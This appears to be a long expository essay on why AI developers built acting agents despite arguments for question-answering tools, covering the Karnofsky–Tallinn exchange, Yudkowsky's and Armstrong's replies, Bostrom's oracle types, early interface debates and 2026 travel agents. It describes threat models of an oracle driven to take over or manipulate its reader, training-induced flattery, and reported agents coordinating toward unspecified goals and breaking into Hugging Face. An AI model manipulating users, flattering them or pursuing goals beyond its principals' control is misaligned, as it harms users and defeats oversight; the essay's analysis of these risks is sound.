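# Why AI researchers kept building agents despite the case for passive tools

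## Tools, agents and the question to be explained

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that has worked out what to do can either tell a person or do it itself. People in the field call a system that reports a tool and a system that acts an agent. Since at least 2005, some people who worry about very capable AI have argued that it should answer questions and leave action to humans. The companies that build the most capable systems built agents instead, and by 2026 they were selling agents that write software and operate web browsers.

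Suppose someone asks for a four-day trip to Lisbon in March, with flights and a hotel near the river, for under $2,000. One system searches, compares prices and returns a page with a flight, a hotel, a total and a couple of alternatives. The traveller then has to open the airline's website and pay. Another system makes the same comparison and then buys the tickets. If the hotel has sold out, the system picks another, and if the new hotel costs more, it may look for a cheaper flight.

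Booking Holdings, the parent company of Booking.com, expanded its travel service Vayo from planning trips to buying them in about a month. *Booking Holdings unveils AI travel startup Vayo* (Bishop, 2026) described Vayo at its October 2026 launch as a service for planning and managing trips. By mid-November it could buy flights, hotel rooms and activities, according to a Taiwanese news report, *Booking.com母公司推AI訂位功能 連競爭對手商品都能代訂* (商傳媒, 2026). It made these purchases through a direct connection to the supplier's computers or by using the supplier's website as a person would. Some suppliers refuse bookings from third parties, so Vayo sends the traveller to those suppliers' own sites to pay.

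Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in his 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Both, he wrote, start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then tells a person what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions score well, while the agent executes A. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, shows the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. Karnofsky found the distinction reassuring, because programmers who can separate the calculation from the execution can always write the tool version. But anyone who has the tool version needs only to add the execution step to turn it into an agent.

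Karnofsky's agent acts once. The products that companies now sell as agents act, observe the result and act again, and *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) writes this loop as a pair of equations:

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ; θ)  and  mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

At step t the system has an observation oₜ, such as a web page showing that the hotel is full, and a memory mₜ of the job so far. The policy π, which runs on an underlying model θ, turns these into an action aₜ. The function μ then updates the memory, and the next observation shows what the action changed. The framework also requires that the actions alter the state of other systems. This separates an agent from a chat assistant, because an agent's wrong booking goes straight into the airline's records, while a wrong answer in a chat window has no effect until somebody relies on it.

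A *tool AI* is a system that computes and reports information or plans, and leaves every action to a person. An *agent* chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using the results of each to choose the next. Its *environment* is whatever it acts on and gets feedback from, such as a game, a web browser or a code repository. A *human in the loop* is a person who must approve or carry out a step before the process continues. A tool always has one, because a person takes every action, but an agent may run without one. The Lisbon system could include one by stopping to show the total for approval before it pays.

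An *oracle* is a system, possibly far more capable than people, that only answers questions. Karnofsky was careful to distinguish it from his tool, which had no goals at all. In the discussions he had read, an oracle had a drive of its own, and people would either confine it or try to design its goals so that it "wished" to answer helpfully. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, treats the two as versions of the same idea, since in both cases a person reads the output and decides what to do with it. The difference hardly matters for a route planner, but it starts to matter when a machine is clever enough to shape its answers to influence the reader.

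### Degrees of agency

Vayo acts as an agent until it reaches the payment page of a supplier that refuses outside bookings, where it becomes a tool again. Many real systems mix the two in this way. One can classify them by who sets the goal, how many steps run without approval, and what the system can access or change.

Engineers were grading how much control humans keep over machines long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, and the car industry's levels of driving automation are a later example. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built a scale based on the role left to the user. They kept the model, tools and computer the same at every level, along with the user's request for help understanding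 how generative AI had affected the American economy since 2022.

A user acting as *operator* does the research and has the system suggest search terms or summarise a report on demand. A *collaborator* edits the system's draft plan and takes on some of the tasks; when the system runs into a paywall, the collaborator decides whether the article is worth the trouble. A *consultant* can comment on the work, pause it and answer questions about which literature to follow, but can no longer take it over. The system contacts an *approver* only when it meets an obstacle it cannot get past or a step that needs approval, while an *observer* just watches. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in 2025, at the collaborator level, despite its name.

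They conclude that autonomy is a design decision. Developers can make a very capable system stop for permission before every action or let a weak one run unattended. The example is persuasive and matters for any explanation of the turn to agents. Better models made long unsupervised runs possible, but someone still had to choose to remove the requirement to stop for permission.

What a system can access or change is a separate setting. A program that can only call a calculator can do very little, even if it runs unsupervised all day. Another may have a browser and a dozen other tools but still ask before using any of them. Vayo searches a traveller's mailbox for existing bookings, but its access is read-only, according to 商傳媒's *砸億元投資 AI Agent 旅遊巨頭推信箱整合工具搶客* (2026), so it cannot alter messages. Outsiders can also limit what an agent does, however capable it is. United Airlines has banned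 AI agents from booking flights for its customers, as Stoltz (2026) noted in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*.

An agent's goal nearly always comes from a person. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a human supplies goals and oversight but does not direct each action. *We the Doomers*, an essay from Western University in Canada, points out that people also supplied the goals of older generations of agents, though programmers wrote those goals as numerical rewards instead of sentences.

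Some researchers think a system doesn't count as an agent if its goals come from people. They would call it a workflow, which *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (2025) defines as a system for managing repetitive tasks that occur in a particular order. In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) hold that today's "agentic" products are engineered workflows of this sort, with goals that people supply. They reserve "agentive" for systems whose goals, identity and learning would arise from within.

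That is a demanding standard, and it leaves out most of what people worry about. A system can empty a bank account while pursuing a goal that somebody else typed in. The typed goal also does not always determine what the system does. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio wrote that agents in a run of incidents had coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified.

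Because so many scales are in use, people who argue about agents are often arguing about different things. In October 2025 the programmer Simon Willison had just accepted that 2025 was the year of agents when he heard the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy say that agents would take more like a decade. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) traced the disagreement to the definition of an agent. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do.) Karpathy meant something close to an employee or an intern, and the products of 2025 fell well short of that.

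### How a language model learns

Most current agents run on a *language model*, a neural network that engineers first train to predict the next piece of text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The engineers then adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right piece, so the penalty is about 0.1 if p was 0.9 and 4.6 if p was 0.01. After a huge number of these adjustments, using a large fraction of all digitised text, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, including a travel itinerary.

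A network at this stage does not take actions such as making bookings. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* argues that a bare language model is not an agent because it keeps no memory and pursues no goal from one exchange to the next. But Bengio observes that the people who wrote the training text were pursuing goals, and a network that imitates the text picks up those goal-directed patterns along with the grammar.

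*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and engineers adjust the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Unlike imitation, RL does not require examples of the task done well, only a way to score the result, so a model can find methods that nobody demonstrated.

Bengio distinguishes several uses of reinforcement learning. Developers reward a model for reaching correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, and it learns to write out a chain of reasoning first. They also reward it for replies that human raters approve of, which unintentionally encourages flattery. Neither use makes a system an agent, since a system trained in both ways can still only answer. In what Bengio calls "agentic training", the model practises on tasks that require action, such as using software or dealing with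 people, and is scored on whether it completes them. To act, it needs a *scaffold*, ordinary software that runs its proposed actions and feeds back the results. After training ends, the model is no longer scored but continues to behave as if it were.

### Timeline, 2005 to 2026

- **2005:** early arguments for machines that only answer questions
- **2011:** Karnofsky's conversation with the investor Jaan Tallinn, in a transcript from GiveWell (2011)
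- **2012:** Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*; Stuart Armstrong's reply, *Tools versus agents*
- **2013:** DeepMind's Atari-playing program
- **2014:** Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*
- **2016:** AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol; Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*
- **2020:** OpenAI's language model GPT-3
- **2022:** ChatGPT
- **2023:** Auto-GPT
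- **2025:** OpenAI's Operator; *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025)
- **July 2026:** the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models
- **September 2026:** Booking.com's agent Lola, subject of Dent (2026), *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*
- **October 2026:** Vayo

### The puzzle

Karnofsky thought in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how advanced AI would work, because practically all the software he knew of could run as a tool. For a while he seemed right, since the original ChatGPT only answered users. Towards the end of 2024, as *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* recounts, developers began promoting agents as the next big advance, and the products followed quickly.

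They did this when the warnings were already in print, and some builders had known of them for years. In the 2011 conversation, Tallinn recalled a speech by Moshe Looks, whom he described as the lead AGI developer at Google. Looks had urged other developers to listen to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity. This account is second-hand and concerns one man. Awareness of the danger also need not have led anyone to build tools, since Yudkowsky's own institute, to Karnofsky's frustration, concentrated on agents with better goals.

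The AI industry now mainly builds and promotes agents, but not everyone uses them. In August 2026 AI tools of every kind still accounted for less than 1 per cent of hotel nights booked, according to 商傳媒. At least in travel, companies were investing well before many customers used AI to book, which makes their choice to build agents harder to explain by existing demand.

There are several explanations for why researchers kept building agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which is critical of the AI companies, says the companies make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Karnofsky had already heard in 2012 that people would build agents to outrun rival teams. Gwern argued that agents would be better at thinking as well as at acting. All of these explanations could be true, and probably more than one is. Each could also reinforce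 the others. For example, a laboratory that trains a model to act because it scores better then has an agent to sell, and the income pays for more training of the same kind.

Builders' own explanations of why they chose agents are weak evidence. A company launching a product has an incentive to say that customers asked for it, and one that fears criticism has an incentive to present its choice as a duty or a necessity. Critics infer motives from outside. People can also be sincere but wrong about why they did something. The order of events is harder to distort. DeepMind had an agent playing Atari games in 2013, more than a decade before agents became a mass-market product, so the preference for agents cannot have begun with demand from today's customers.

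## The case for machines that only answer, and the first replies

People were arguing about whether to build AI agents long before anyone could build one worth worrying about. In December 2005, in a thread called "Passive AI" on SL4, a mailing list about smarter-than-human AI, Michael Wilson compared the proposal under discussion to Nick Bostrom's idea of building an oracle and putting questions to it. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and *Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, credits him with the name. Wilson had been studying how to build an oracle and thought it would be hard, but much easier than Yudkowsky's plans for "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that would act in the world by itself with goals in harmony with human ones.

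Wilson also thought an oracle would be "a tremendously dangerous thing to have around". If the head of a company asks it how to double profits and then follows the plan it prints, the oracle's calculation has determined the outcome, even though a person carried out the plan. He was harshest about letting the public use one, which he called "hopelessly naive", since some fool would soon ask it how to build a self-improving AI to serve his own ends. But he expected an oracle to reduce the risk if careful people used it in secret.

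In *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) said he had no settled opinion, then quoted these objections and answered them. He argued that an oracle's job is easier to specify than an agent's. Whoever launches a superintelligent agent to improve the world has to tell it what counts as an improvement, and the proposal then in circulation was "humanity's extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Bostrom suggested giving an oracle a more limited task, such as finding the most accurate answer possible within 5 seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and printing it on 10 pages. His argument depended on finding rules that would stop the machine from, for example, turning the universe into computer hardware to improve its answer. With such rules, people could ask the oracle for a cancer drug, or for advice on how to build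 more ambitious AI.

Bostrom presumed that Wilson's fool, who would put dangerous questions to an oracle, would otherwise build a dangerous agent directly. He also thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a friendly world-changing AI.

These two emails already mix three claims that later writers often failed to separate. The first is that a tool or oracle would be *safer* than an agent of equal ability. The second is that it is *feasible*, meaning that somebody could build a very capable machine that only answers. The third is that people able to build either kind would *choose* the one that only answers. A person can believe any of these and doubt the others. Wilson thought an oracle feasible and, in the right hands, safer, but his fool is a reason to doubt that people would stop at building one.

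### Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011

Donors kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, so Karnofsky talked to its supporters. He and Tallinn spoke by telephone on 10 May and exchanged emails until 24 June (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, said on the call that he found the terms "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they might not apply to whatever actually happened. He never mentions oracles in the edited transcript. He suggested that a company like Google or Facebook might, within a few years, change people's opinions about what intelligent systems are. Tallinn, who put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits, had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that the actions people associate with defusing the bomb might be the ones most likely to set it off.

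Karnofsky said that if people can design a computer to calculate what the world would look like after each possible action, they can design it as an oracle, which would report the results instead of acting on them. Tallinn worried that the calculation itself could do harm, for instance if the machine took over the planet's matter to produce or check its answer. Karnofsky thought this assumed too much about how the machine would come to exist. He suggested that prediction might develop the way arithmetic did, where computers surpassed people almost as soon as people understood it well enough to program it, without rewriting their own code.

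Tallinn admitted that he hadn't considered this, and answered a day later that an oracle that could improve itself but didn't would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. In his example, the master program repeatedly asks the oracle which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates even though the oracle only answers questions.

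Karnofsky replied on 15 May with the example of Google Maps. It gives directions but doesn't drive the car unless the owner manages to hook it up to the car as a "master", a step he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

He was right that turning a route planner into a self-driving car was not "easy" in 2011, because a vehicle needs sensors, motors and years of engineering before it can follow the planner's directions. A system that writes text needs much less added to it, because computers already execute typed commands, as the builders of scaffolds for language models later found. His prediction that people would not find such a change "tempting" has held up less well. Companies have put a great deal of money into self-driving cars, and Booking Holdings took about a month to extend Vayo from planning trips to buying them.

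### The program that reports

On 18 May Karnofsky wrote out the program he had in mind. With the names shortened, it looks like this:

```
U = build_utility(read_request())
for each action a in A:
    outcome = f(a, D)
    score = U(outcome)
    if score > best_score: best_score = score, best = a
report(best)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a utility function U, a rule that gives every outcome a number. For the trip to Lisbon, U would give a room near the river a higher number than an equally cheap one out of town. The second line starts working through A, the list of all possible actions. For each action a, the predictor f estimates what would happen, using a fixed data set D, and U scores that prediction. The fifth line keeps the action if it beats the best one so far. When the list runs out, the last line displays the winner, broken into parts, with predictions for different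 times and under different assumptions. The whole program amounts to

a\* = arg max U(f(a, D)), taken over every a in A, followed by report(a\*).

Karnofsky believed that only the prediction function, f, would need to do anything that people and computers could not already do in 2011. He pictured f as using the human method of prediction with better hardware and more data. He asked Tallinn which function worried him, and Tallinn named f.

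Replacing "report" with "execute" turns the tool into an agent of the kind Karnofsky later defined. The five lines above it, which contain all the planning and prediction, stay the same. A reader's comment in *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* describes the same swap and points out that reversing it turns any such agent back into a tool.

The edited program still lacks the loop that today's agents have. To add one, a programmer would have the program put the result of each action into D and start again from the second line. In the version that reports, a person reads the result, decides, acts and comes back with another request. The loop lets the program continue without that person. The program also needs a means of acting, and Karnofsky pointed out that software able only to send packets of data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human.

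On 25 May Tallinn sent four questions, and Karnofsky answered them the next day.

1. Would the program need a full oracle inside it to count as an AGI? Karnofsky had been thinking of it as a form of oracle already and wasn't sure what Tallinn meant.
2. Would it be trivial to make the program act, by adding a main loop that uses the predictor to maximise a stated goal? "Probably though not definitely," Karnofsky wrote.
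3. Would asking the program to improve its own code be the obvious way to make it more powerful? Maybe, but Karnofsky expected an owner to ask for weapons and medical advances first.
4. If several groups had such programs, would each group feel enormous pressure to improve its predictions, to sabotage its rivals, and to cut the time its program spent idle while waiting for a person? Karnofsky said yes, and especially to the sabotage, but the matter didn't seem very relevant to him.

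The fourth question has held up best, and Karnofsky's reason for dismissing it now looks like his weakest. He expected whoever first switched on such a program to gain a decisive advantage, even with a head start of a single day, so the contest would end before a slow human reader could become a handicap. Instead, several companies have spent years building similar systems side by side, and none has won outright. Throughout those years, time spent waiting for a user has put a system at a disadvantage.

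His argument about villains was better. He wrote that a greedy owner of the program could ask it how to take over the world and then follow the instructions. Such an owner would be very unlikely to want it to rewrite itself and act alone, particularly after reading the Singularity Institute's warnings, so even a selfish owner would prefer the tool. But the argument only applies to an owner who believes the machine might seize control and who has the whole world to lose. Neither is true of a firm deciding whether its software should press the "buy" button on a hotel site.

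The two also disagreed about how developers would behave. Tallinn observed that software teams are always looking for programming talent and would find a way to use a young AGI as a programmer. Karnofsky bet that teams would use it only in clearly "safe" ways, such as asking it for improvements and considering them. He allowed that specialised programs might run improvement loops on particular parts of the job, but he did not expect teams to assign an open-ended task with full authority to intervene in the world.

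By late June, Tallinn had restated Karnofsky's position as a probability of 99 per cent or more that the first AGI would be this kind of planner, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn himself put the probability of all three at less than 10 per cent simply because so many things had to go right together, and probably less than 1 per cent after weighing the other evidence. Karnofsky said the restatement was close enough to his view, though not exact. He thought it more likely that narrower programs would make the institute's work obsolete before any AGI existed.

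Karnofsky thought he and Tallinn disagreed about philosophy, such as how to act on low probabilities, and about what he called "social science-type intuitions", meaning how people would be likely to use a particular sort of AI. He saw hardly any disagreement about computer science. Tallinn saw little value in pursuing this diagnosis, but it was a good one, since both men were looking at the same program and much of their disagreement was over what somebody would do with its last line.

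### The essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky took the argument to a wider audience in May 2012, claiming that a tool would be safer than an agent. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the case for a Friendly agent, he put the chance of catastrophe on launching it above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them as they go. With a tool, he argued, people could inspect its predictions, try things out and make corrections.

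He cited existing software to support his claim that tools should be the "default picture". Google Search and the chess program Rybka display results. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have listed its candidates with a score beside each.

Karnofsky had already heard three objections. Some people told him that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code and would therefore be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and still be a tool. Others said that a tool would have to act in order to gather data. He answered that it would work with the data it was given and explain what other data it could use. The third objection was that people would build agents to outrun rival teams. Karnofsky replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed"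 and would have no patience for a theory of Friendliness either, so security measures were the way to deal with them.

That last answer is reasonable as advice to donors, but as a forecast it concedes the point, because its only claim is that people who raced to build agents would be behaving badly.

Yudkowsky had already written about oracles in *Dreams of Friendliness*, where he argued that a machine needs goals even to decide how to think, since it has to choose what to learn and pick one answer from a vast number of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it ignored ordinary software, which finds answers without having goals. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012), written with help from Luke Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman, was more specific and criticized the pseudocode.

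Yudkowsky started with the line that tries every action. Google Maps doesn't check every route, because there are far too many. A standard method, A\* search, extends the most promising partial route first, ranking each by g + h, where g is the distance covered so far and h is an estimate of the distance left. A faster version ranks by g + w·h, with w greater than 1, and guarantees only that its route is at most w times as long as the best one. If w is 1.5 and the best route is 100 kilometres, it may return a route of up to 150 kilometres. The plan therefore depends on how the program searches as well as on what the user wanted. Yudkowsky thought that nobody could expect to get near the one best answer for planning in general.

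Yudkowsky next turned to the predictor, which Karnofsky imagined would copy the human method and run it faster. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the Rubik's Cube. It took about 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing new software, not by running their native planning ability for longer. A machine meant to out-plan humanity would have to be able to do the same, which makes it much less like a calculator.

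Reporting the answer to the user raises another problem. The chess computer Deep Blue's full explanation for recommending a pawn move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations, and humans may be unable to check an explanation of why a certain DNA sequence will cure cancer. If the designers therefore require that the user understand the plan and believe true things about it, the program is then selecting words for their effect on a person. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine reports, with 99.999 per cent reliability, that the patient will soon die. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the prediction is accurate and the disease is gone at no cost.

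The example is exaggerated, and Yudkowsky did not claim that this particular failure was bound to happen. But a mild version of the problem has turned up in practice, because the flattery Bengio describes affects even systems that only answer.

In the comments, Karnofsky made his proposal more precise by using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. He proposed a program that would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but contain no procedure for carrying it out. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own sensory input, so nobody could tell what its internal models referred to or give it a goal in the outside world. Describing a plan's effects is also hard. If one of two plans for getting a grandmother out of a burning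 house would destroy her music collection, a program with no record of people valuing music may not mention the loss.

Karnofsky conceded that these problems sounded difficult but noted that programmers overcome them all the time. He couldn't make sense of the raw calculations inside Google Maps, but he could read its map. Yudkowsky distrusted the analogy. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, and he thought its recommendations would be considerably harder to explain.

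These arguments mainly concern feasibility, and they concern safety only for badly built tools. Yudkowsky left open that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design, and said he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain when a human approves a machine's suggestion. Karnofsky could have accepted nearly every technical point and still held that an agent built from the same faulty parts would be worse, because nobody would check its plans before it acted. The original ChatGPT later showed that a system that only answers could be useful across a very wide range of subjects. It didn't show that this holds for a machine far smarter than its users, which is the case Yudkowsky was writing about.

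Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, extended the argument about reports in *Tools versus agents*. A superintelligent planner's best plan would probably be a list of errands, such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician. No reader could tell what the errands would lead to, so people would have to rely on the summary, and a bad rule for writing summaries could be as deadly as a bad goal. Armstrong did find one real difference, which was that an agent could carry out a plan to kill people one after another, while people following such a plan would become suspicious after the second death and stop. But then the only plans worth proposing would be ones that nobody wants to stop until it's too late. He concluded that a tool seemed slightly safer than an agent, "but not by much".

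One reader objected that Armstrong had assumed an opaque machine, when many AI systems of the day stored their knowledge in a form people could read. Armstrong's assumption fits later systems better, because neural networks became the standard way to build capable systems and it is still hard to see why a large network produced a given answer.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Armstrong preferred oracles to tools and had co-written the main paper on oracles, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012). The three turned to oracles because controlling a superintelligence in general had proved considerably harder than people expected. They examined ways to control a machine that acts on the world only by answering, and found that even this narrow approach presents "considerable challenges". Karnofsky complained that they never considered his kind of tool, which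 has no drives. If he was right, the difficulties they found are evidence against the safety of oracles but not against the safety of his tool.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the tool as one of four types of AI. The definitions below follow *Superintelligence 15* and *Superintelligence 16*, two discussions from an online reading group on the book. The right-hand column applies each definition to the trip to Lisbon.

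| Type | What it does | The trip to Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Names the best flight and hotel when the traveller asks |
| Genie | Carries out a high-level command, then waits for another | Books the trip and stops |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own in pursuit of possibly long-range aims | Arranges the traveller's holidays every year |
| Tool | Has a design that does not aim at goal-directed behaviour | Lists fares and rooms, like a search page |

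Even an AI that did an office job on its own would count as a "sovereign". Genies and sovereigns differ little, and either could describe what it was about to do before doing it. Bostrom thought a genie looked more dangerous than an oracle. He also saw little use in a genie under heavy physical confinement, since its owners might do better to ask it for blueprints than to let it act in the world.

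Bostrom saw no obvious way to rank the types by safety. Even an oracle that works perfectly can be misused by whoever is allowed to question it. A tool is designed without a goal, but by the reading group's account, Bostrom argued that a powerful enough search for solutions amounts to much the same thing. One member of the group pointed out in reply that anyone can pause an ordinary constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, and predict its next steps exactly. Another thought the talk of goals missed what advocates of tools cared about, which was that a tool does nothing until somebody prompts it. That point holds despite Bostrom's argument, at least for plans a reader can understand, because a dangerous plan on a screen does no harm until someone carries it out.

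### Whether anyone would choose a tool

Bostrom also held that each of the four types could more or less emulate the others, so all four could ultimately do the same things. If so, a company that can build a powerful tool can also build an agent, and it chooses which to build. The published replies to Karnofsky were mostly about whether a tool would be safe and whether anyone could build one, and much less about that choice.

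In the paragraph of his reply that has held up best, Yudkowsky argued that Karnofsky had focused on programs that show people information, which are the ones people notice, but that most code does nothing of the kind. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission, a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's input, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. For programs like these, designers usually find that human advice adds too little to be worth getting.

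Readers said similar things under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 post that reprinted this part of the essay for discussion. One listed driverless cars, autopilots, guided missiles and pacemakers, and predicted that "tools won't remain mere tools for long", because letting them act makes them faster and more capable. Another went further and said that people always build whatever they can, as they had built the atomic bomb. That claim is too broad. Someone replied that nobody seems to have built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon meant to spread as much fallout as possible. People leave terrible things unbuilt when they have little to gain from them. Agents offer their builders immediate benefits, so incentives explain why people build them better than human nature does.

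Karnofsky's own proposals also allowed a tool to become an agent. In the essay, he suggested letting a tool skip particular steps of human review when it gathered data, once those steps had clearly worked as intended. In the exchange about AIXI, he wrote that "more automation may be called for" after the program had reliably produced safe policies. This is sensible engineering, but it turns a tool into an agent one approval at a time, and it relies on developers to be sure of the machine before they remove human review.

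Steven Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, later separated the two kinds of objection. He assumed that researchers could make an oracle safe and addressed the argument, drawn from Gwern's essay, that nobody will stick to oracles because agents do more and do it faster. Byrnes replied that any safe design will have a more powerful but less safe rival, so society will have to agree to stop somewhere. He thought oracles were a good place to stop because outsiders might be able to check a rule that an AGI may only put pixels on a screen. This was a weaker claim than Karnofsky's, since Karnofsky had forecast that people would choose tools and Byrnes argued only that they could agree to. One commenter doubted that keeping people in the loop only technically would make much practical difference. In 2022 Byrnes added a note that the post had errors and no longer reflected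 his thinking.

Nobody had made such an agreement in 2012, and Yudkowsky's paragraph gives another reason to doubt the forecast, unrelated to money or rivals. He wrote that AI programmers were generally more interested in getting cars to drive themselves than in "just" doing Google Maps, and that the branches of the field that used human help were mostly those where the machines couldn't yet work without it.

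## Delegation or control: the argument among software designers

Long before Karnofsky's essay, software designers argued about whether programs should act for people. They wanted to know whether people would understand such a program, whether it would do the job properly, and who would be responsible when it didn't. They hardly discussed the danger of a machine escaping human control.

The disagreement grew out of two traditions in early computing. *Augmentation* means designing machines to extend what a person can do while the person stays in charge. *Automation* means designing them to do a task in a person's place.

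The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider began his case for augmentation, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), with his own working day. In 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he counted as work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, though he admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners make out speech over noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He proposed that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the searching, calculating and plotting in between.

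AI researchers were already writing programs to reason without a human partner. One program proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, and made similar mistakes. Licklider did not want to argue with these researchers, so he conceded that machines alone would probably do most of the thinking in the distant future, and argued for a partnership between humans and computers only until then. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He also noticed that the human operators who remained in some large control systems mainly did the jobs that engineers had found infeasible to automate. Yudkowsky made much the same point about AI 52 years later.

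Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), imagined an architect designing a building at a screen three feet wide, with a computer as his "clerk". The computer draws the hillside, looks up catalogue data and calculates that one window will dazzle drivers on the road above between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about the window. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system made up of a person and his equipment, language, methods and training. It was fair to assume in 1962 that an architect would be trained, but by the 1990s computer companies were selling to people who had no training and didn't want any.

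### The debates of 1997

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated the question in front of other designers in January and March 1997, and a magazine published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the result at once and can easily undo it. He wanted people to understand what was on the screen, predict what it would do and take responsibility for the outcome.

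He showed videos of his laboratory's programs. FilmFinder displayed some 1,500 films as coloured dots, plotted by year and popularity. The user dragged sliders to remove films that were too long or of the wrong kind. The display updated within a tenth of a second, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films were left. LifeLines, made for Maryland's Department of Juvenile Justice, put a young offender's whole case history on one screen so that a caseworker would see a note about suicide risk without looking for it.

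His best evidence came from a similar display of 4,700 young offenders, which plotted each one's age against the number of days officials took to choose a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and many cases had taken far longer. The display also showed odd lines of dots that his team took for a bug. Clicking on them revealed a group of teenagers whom police had arrested for possessing narcotics in one county on the same day. Shneiderman argued that nobody could have programmed an agent to look for this pattern, because nobody knew it was there.

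Maes meant something broader by "agent" than AI safety writers later did. Her agents learned a user's interests and adapted as they changed, took the initiative, and kept running while the user did other things. She gave three reasons for wanting them. First, the web changed every day and was too disorganised to display as a whole, whereas twenty years earlier a file stayed where its owner had put it. Second, the new users were consumers who couldn't program their video recorders. Third, people were using computers for more and more things. She said there was "no other solution than to delegate" once the workload passed a certain point.

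Her example for the web was Letizia, a program by her colleague Henry Lieberman. It recorded the pages a person visited, extracted their common keywords, and searched the pages linked from the current one for matches. Someone who often read about scuba diving would learn that an entertainment site had pages on diving in Florida. By the definitions used in the argument over AI safety, Letizia was a tool, because it suggested pages and left the user to open them.

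Another of Maes's programs, Kasbah, was an agent in the stricter sense. An owner could tell it to sell a U2 album within two months, ask for $12 at first, go no lower than $9, and avoid lowering the price until the end of that period. It then negotiated with buyers and their agents by itself. Her group had tried it with 200 people and was preparing a version for 15,000 at MIT.

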